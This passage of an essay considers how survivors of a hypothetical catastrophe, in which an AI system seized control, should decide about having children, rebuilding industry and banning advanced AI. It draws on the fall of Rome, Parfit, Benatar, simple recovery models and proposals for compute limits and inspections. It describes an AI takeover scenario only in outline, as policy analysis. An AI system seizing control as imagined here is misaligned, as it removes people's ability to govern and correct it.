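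The surviving skeletons may also include too many poor people, because many Romans cremated their dead until the first century AD and richer families may have done so more often. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this bias explains the whole trend. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), thinks it might undermine the entire dataset. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* replies that Devereaux is unusual among ancient historians in doubting that health got much worse under Rome.

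Other studies of bones do not settle the matter. The University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman's average height over 2000 years* reports that men's average height in England rose from 167 cm to 170 cm under Roman rule, but Jongman and colleagues point out that the study has only three observations for that period. A survey of more than 15,000 skeletons, described in *People were healthier in the early Middle Ages than in later centuries* (2018), compares early medieval Europeans with their descendants rather than with Romans. It does support Kemp's point about survivors, because the generations born just after the sixth-century plague had more resources per person and were healthier. Quade and Gowland note in *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse* that researchers have sometimes struggled to link political upheaval to signs of ill health in bones.

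The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins looked mainly at people's possessions and concluded that living standards in the west fell for everyone, "from peasants to kings". In an extract published by Oxford University Press as *The Fall of Rome*, he describes a north Italian peasant of the Roman period who might eat from plates made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Almost all of this disappeared. According to passages of the book transcribed in Friedemann's *Ward-Perkins "The Fall of Rome"*, potters in Britain stopped using the wheel for almost 300 years. Tiled roofs may have taken up to a thousand years to become common again in Italy.

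Devereaux reports that cattle averaged 120 cm in height under Rome but 112 cm in the early Middle Ages, smaller than before the Romans came, and that the number of inhabited sites in one area near Rome fell by three-quarters. The site count may exaggerate the deaths, because wooden villages are harder to find than stone ones, and Kemp warns that archaeologists can mistake people who moved away for people who died. But on one estimate, Italy, Spain and Gaul did not regain their Roman populations until the thirteenth century or shortly before. Devereaux argues that trade had let each region grow what suited it best, so when trade shrank, the same land fed fewer people.

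Both sides could be right. People who survived the fall of Rome may have been healthier than their great-grandparents while living in worse houses with worse tools. An average among survivors also leaves out everyone who died. Thigh bones and broken pots are not good evidence of whether people were free, although freedom is a large part of what people gain when a dominating state falls.

### Losing a ruler without losing the services

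Kemp does not want anyone to welcome a future collapse. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, he writes, almost every measure of quality of life improved, and by more than in the country's stable neighbours. He would not expect the same if Denmark's government fell, because a collapse is worse for people the more their state helps them and the more they rely on it.

An AI controlling system could be as brutal as the worst states and as useful as the best. It might kill its opponents while running everyone's hospitals, and people could be glad it was gone but still die without the services it had provided. Ward-Perkins describes a milder version among the Romans, who bought their pots from expert potters and relied on professional soldiers for defence. When both disappeared, nobody else had the skills to replace them. The least Romanised areas, such as Brittany and the Basque country, resisted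 the invaders best. He concludes that being "a little 'backward'" was better in those circumstances.

The eastern half of the Roman empire suggests that survivors should try to keep trade going. It held together, and most of it prospered in the fifth and early sixth centuries, with new stone farmhouses, plenty of coins and busy potteries. Trade seems to have mattered more to people's comfort than any particular emperor. But it depended on safe seas and a common currency, which the state had provided. Survivors of an AI catastrophe who want to keep the benefits of trade without their old ruler would have to find another way to protect travellers and settle debts.

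### Reasons to continue and to restore industry

The best-known argument for continuing as a population comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would think the opposite. His reason was that the surviving 1% could have descendants for as long as the Earth remained habitable, and civilisation had existed for only a few thousand years.

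The survivors of a catastrophe are in the position of the 1% who survive in Parfit's thought experiment. If he is right, their decision to have children could matter more than all the harm the controlling system did to the people it killed. That may be too much to ask a grieving person to believe, but the argument doesn't depend on whether they feel it is true.

The number of people who could live in the future is a weaker argument for restoring industry than for avoiding extinction. Suppose survivors remain farmers, their population levels off at 100 million, and they live 50 years on average. About two million people would then be born each year. At the lower of the natural extinction risks that Rodriguez used, one in 870,000 a year, such a society would last 870,000 years on average and contain about 1.7 trillion people, roughly fifteen times as many as have ever been born. An industrial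 society might last longer because it could deflect an asteroid, but it might also destroy itself within a few centuries.

The stronger case for industry is that it relieves suffering. In societies without modern medicine, about half of children died before adulthood. Today about 4% die before the age of five. Without modern medicine, a village with 100 births a year would bury more than 40 of those children, even if their parents were free, well fed and kind. Rodriguez pointed out that clean water and oral rehydration would prevent many of those deaths without factories. But antibiotics, vaccines and safe surgery need glass, steel, refrigeration and chemists. Giving up industry permanently would mean accepting the deaths they could prevent in every later generation.

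In *The Precipice*, Ord adds an argument about the past, drawing on Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. People inherit farming, medicine and law from ancestors they cannot repay, so they owe it to their successors to pass these things on. The argument is persuasive for knowledge that only a few survivors possess. It does not require survivors to restore everything they inherited, because some of it is harmful, such as nerve gas and, in this case, the plans for the controlling system.

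William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people count morally no less than people alive now, and that a good life is worth creating. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson argued instead that we should favour making existing people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. On Narveson's view, survivors who have no children do not wrong the children they might have had. But they may still harm one another, because if nobody has children, after sixty years every farmer, nurse and well-digger will be over sixty, and the youngest survivors will eventually have no one to look after them.

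### The argument against having descendants

*Antinatalism* is the view that it is wrong to have children. David Benatar defends it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he argues that pain and pleasure are asymmetric. If someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. On this view, never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback. Benatar concludes that being born is always a harm and that humanity should gradually die out.

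Critics reject the asymmetry. If the absence of pain can be good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure cannot be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar replies that the asymmetry explains the common belief that people have a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. Other theories can explain that belief too, for instance by treating preventing harm as more urgent than creating benefits. Most people also say they are glad to be alive, although Benatar thinks they are bad judges of how good their lives are.

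If his argument is sound, it was equally sound before the catastrophe, so it gives survivors no special reason to stop having children. A more modest objection depends on their situation. Parents in a ruined country might expect a child to go hungry, or fear that the system will return and rule the child for life. This objection weakens as harvests improve and years pass without an attack. People who find it convincing can decide not to have children, but it would not justify a council in forbidding others to have them.

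### How likely a second attempt is to end the same way

Another fear is that rebuilding would eventually recreate whatever caused the catastrophe. One family of models represents this risk by having civilisation move between stages, with a probability for each move. After a collapse, people struggle to survive, then live without industry, then regain it. This begins a dangerous period in which they can make weapons or machines capable of causing another collapse. The danger ends only when they have settlements so far apart that no single disaster could reach them all.

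The simplest version reduces to a short formula. Suppose that each attempt at an advanced society succeeds with probability $s$ and collapses with probability $c$. Otherwise it ends in a permanent disaster, such as extinction or a tyranny that nobody can remove. After a collapse, people recover and try again with probability $r$. If $P$ is the chance of eventual success, then

$$P = s + c\,r\,P, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{s}{1 - cr}$$

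Nobody knows the real values, but suppose $s$ is 0.6, $c$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.8. The chance of eventual success is then 0.6 divided by 0.76, or about 0.79, compared with 0.6 if no society ever recovered.

Recovery also gives people more chances to fail permanently. In the example, each attempt has a 0.1 chance of ending in permanent disaster, and the chance over all the attempts is about 0.13. Success remains six times as likely as permanent disaster, because repeated attempts multiply both chances by the same amount. Someone who thinks a permanent AI tyranny would be more than six times as bad as success would be good should therefore oppose even a single attempt, whether or not recovery is possible.

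That comparison gives no value to a society that never tries. The models do the same by counting permanent stagnation as a failure. Readers who would be content with 870,000 years of farming villages will not accept this assumption, and neither will those who think an industrial society could stop short of the most dangerous machines.

The formula also assumes that every attempt is alike, which is unlikely. The first society to rebuild would probably burn much of the remaining coal and oil, and by the second or third there might be little phosphate rock left for fertiliser. But people who remember a catastrophe might be more careful. The table shows both possibilities, with the same starting numbers and a 0.1 chance of permanent disaster in every attempt.

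| Assumption about later attempts | Chance of eventual success before the first attempt | Chance at the start of the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are alike | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Each is 10 points less likely to succeed than the one before, and 10 points more likely to collapse | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| People learn once, so that later attempts have $s$ = 0.7 and $c$ = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The difference looks small to someone planning before a collapse, because they will probably never need a second attempt, but it is much larger for survivors, who have already used up the first.

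The catastrophe also gives survivors evidence that earlier planners lacked. Suppose that before it, people thought it equally likely that advanced societies collapse 10% of the time or 50% of the time. One collapse would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 83%. Survivors who reused the old estimates would underestimate the risk of another collapse if they rebuilt an advanced society.

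The models imply that saving coal and metal for later societies could matter more than recovering quickly if shortages limit the number of attempts to rebuild. They also imply that slow progress is much more harmful after dangerous technology returns than before. If the dangerous period carries a 0.2% yearly risk of another collapse, a setback that prolongs it by ten years adds about two percentage points to the total risk. Ten extra years of farming beforehand would add almost nothing. Survivors who want time to think should therefore take it before they restore dangerous technology.

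### Whether good values would come back

The second society might also be crueller or more reckless than the one that collapsed. MacAskill argued in 2025 that a global catastrophe could destroy the existing democracies, and that the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again. He expects the culture that emerged afterwards to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. Beckstead had earlier worried that a catastrophe could halt social progress or shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones.

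A later reply argues that both are too confident. It predicts that democracies would survive disproportionately well after a nuclear war fought over advanced AI and the severe cooling that followed. This fits Boyd and Wilson's ranking of islands, in which Australia, New Zealand and Iceland did well. The reply also predicts that values after a recovery would be about as good as today's, and that most surviving societies would keep or regain democracy, though they might be less democratic than now.

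Part of the case is a count of how often democracy arose independently. An AI model listed 74 major civilisations and scored each for how democratic it was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. Four appeared to have developed democracy on their own: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. The person who ran the exercise checked only the borderline cases and called the evidence weak.

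If each isolated society had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one out of 36 would do so is

$$1 - \left(\frac{70}{74}\right)^{36} \approx 0.86$$

This is less comforting than it looks, because on average only two of the 36 would be democratic, and people living in the other 34 would gain little from those two. The calculation also assumes that the 74 civilisations are a fair sample of what survivors might create, and that survivors start with no memory of elections. Most survivors today would have seen or at least heard of an election, which is a strong reason to expect more than two democracies unless recovery takes so many generations that the memory fades.

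An AI catastrophe might harm democracies that had given AI systems control of everything more than poor dictatorships that could not afford such systems. People ruled by an AI system for decades might also have learned to wait for instructions. The studies of East Germany and Cambodia found opposite effects on political engagement, so they give little basis for predicting what people would believe after living under an AI system.

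Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk, discussed both whether societies would recover and how good the recovery would be in a 2023 chapter on collapse. A violent or secretive society would probably handle dangerous technology badly, which would lower $s$ in the formula and raise the chance of permanent disaster. A rapid recovery under a military government could therefore leave humanity in more danger than a slow one under governments that people can remove.

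Even a temporary decline in values could do permanent damage if it came at the wrong time. The reply to MacAskill and Beckstead accepts this. A cruel government might ordinarily last only fifty years, but if it built a powerful AI system in that time, it could give the system its own aims. This is one of the better reasons for survivors to restore courts and elections before advanced computing, even if the engineers are ready first.

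### Rebuilding everything except the dangerous part

Survivors can keep some modern technology and give up the rest. Samuel Butler imagined a selective ban of this kind in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a country that gave up many of its machines centuries earlier. A scholar there had argued that machines were evolving and would one day rule the people who tended them, and the opponents of machines won a civil war over the idea.

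They then argued for years about where to set the cut-off and whether to save a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. In the end they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, including the mangle. Butler was joking, but the difficulty is real. A cut-off date is easy to apply but has little to do with danger. If survivors banned everything invented after 1950, for example, they would give up the measles vaccine and keep nuclear weapons.

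E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes a society that never limited its reliance on machines. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and carries their conversations. Nobody understands the whole of it any more. When it begins to fail, people learn to put up with each new fault, and when it stops, they die. The only survivors are exiles living on the surface. A dying woman predicts that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow, but her son is sure that humanity has learnt its lesson.

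The son is relying on memory, with no law or inspectors to support it. The exiles would have good reason to remember, but their great-grandchildren would know the Machine only from stories, and might mainly notice that it had kept people warm. Forster's Machine does use force. Its repair equipment drags the son back underground when he escapes to the surface, and kills a woman who comes to help him. But most people in the story die because they cannot live without the Machine. A rule against hostile systems would not have removed that danger, so survivors who feared such dependence would need to limit how much their food and medicine relied on any one system.

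Japan has tried to give up a capability by law. Article 9 of its constitution, written under American occupation and in force since 1947, renounces war and bars the country from ever maintaining land, sea or air forces. In 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Japan created an armed police reserve, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The article has never been amended, but governments argued that it permitted defence, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that it also permitted Japan, in some circumstances, to help defend an ally under attack.

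Japan's constitutional ban on armed forces made each military expansion slow and controversial, and Japan has not fought a war since the ban took effect. The United States' promise to defend the country also helped. Critics can still fairly say that the ban failed, because Japan has one of the world's better-equipped armed forces. A ban on AI might erode in the same way. A government would begin with a system that only defends against other AI systems, and later governments would find that defence required more. Survivors should decide in advance whether the ban covers defensive systems, because they will be under pressure when the question comes up.

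Some people want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, before any catastrophe happens. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for such a ban. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems and require large collections of AI chips to be monitored.

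A limit on computing power suits survivors better than a cut-off date or a rule about purpose, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge intentions. It would also allow nearly all useful machines, including the computers in a hospital scanner. The limit would need regular revision, since better methods could let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips.

### How a ban could be enforced

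For the first few decades, a ban might need no enforcement, because survivors without chip factories could not build new AI hardware and the old chips would gradually fail. The danger would return as industry recovered, at about the time the people who remembered the catastrophe were dying.

A ban would also have to hold everywhere. Suppose 1,000 independent communities could each rebuild a dangerous system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years. Bostrom and two colleagues described a related problem in 2016, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. If many groups can each act alone, and all of them judge the danger honestly but imperfectly, the group that underestimates it most will go ahead.

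Destroying the remaining copies of the system would offer only limited protection, because people might still be able to build another. After the eradication of smallpox, governments kept the virus in only two laboratories. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had made its extinct relative, horsepox, from DNA they had ordered by post. Survivors who destroyed every copy of an AI model would still leave behind the knowledge that such a system was possible, and probably many textbooks on how to build one. They could burn the textbooks too, but then their descendants would be less able to recognise a dangerous project or to understand a dormant copy if they found one.

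Inspections of chip factories and power stations would be more effective, because both are large and very few places could make advanced chips in the early years of a recovery. But inspectors would need the right to enter any region and some force to back it up, and a would-be ruler could use that force to take power. According to The Tyee, Kemp finds in his history that someone always tries to restore the old empire after a collapse.

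Survivors could reduce this danger by separating the inspectors from the people who act on their findings. Each region could send inspectors to its neighbours, publish what they found, and rely on the other regions to stop trading with anyone who broke the ban. A trade boycott is slower than an army and might fail against a region that needed nothing from outside. But making advanced chips takes materials and skills from many places, so a region that cut itself off would also find it harder to build the system.

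### Who may decide, and for how long

The three choices affect different people, so different groups should make them. The people who would raise children should decide whether to have them. A town can reasonably decide for itself whether to reopen a steelworks, as long as the steelworks does not poison the river for the next town. An AI system that could escape control would endanger everyone, and no single town or country could consent to that risk on behalf of the rest.

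Requiring everyone's consent would let a single village block rebuilding forever. That might be acceptable for a system that could take over the world, but not for the computers a hospital needs. Survivors could let each region approve ordinary machines and require agreement from most regions, including the poorest, before anyone built a system above the computing limit. A refusal would harm people who depend on a treatment that only such a system could provide, so they should have a hearing before the vote, and other regions should help pay for whatever alternative exists.

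Engineers would know the most about the dangers, but they would also gain the most from a restart. AI companies that now plan for the aftermath of a catastrophe have a similar conflict of interest. Engineers could testify without having the deciding vote. So could the people who defeated the system, since courage in a war doesn't show that they have good judgement about computing.

Whether a ban can bind people not yet born is an old question. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Burke's idea of a partnership between generations suggests instead that people should not lightly undo what their ancestors settled. Neither principle works well alone. A ban that lapsed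 every 19 years unless renewed would face five renewals in a century, and if each had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have only a 59% chance of lasting the century.

Parfit raised a complication about what survivors owe these later people. A decision as large as restoring industry would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people would exist. Someone born into a poor farming society could not complain that the ban had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit still thought it could be wrong to choose a worse future over a better one, even if nobody in the worse future could point to a personal loss.

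The best argument for a ban is that descendants can repeal it, whereas they might never be able to remove a system that had taken control. This argument holds only if they remain able to repeal the ban and rebuild the technology. A ban would be almost as permanent as the tyranny it was meant to prevent if it were enforced by a government that no one could remove, or if it involved destroying all knowledge of computing. A constitutional rule against government by machines can be permanent, but a ban on the technology itself should be open to repeal.

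A workable compromise would keep the ban by default but review it publicly about every twenty years, when a large majority of regions could relax it. Reviewers would need to know what the system had done and how it had gained power. Survivors could print the evidence of both with the text of the ban and keep copies in every region, so that people voting a century later could judge whether the reasons for it still applied.
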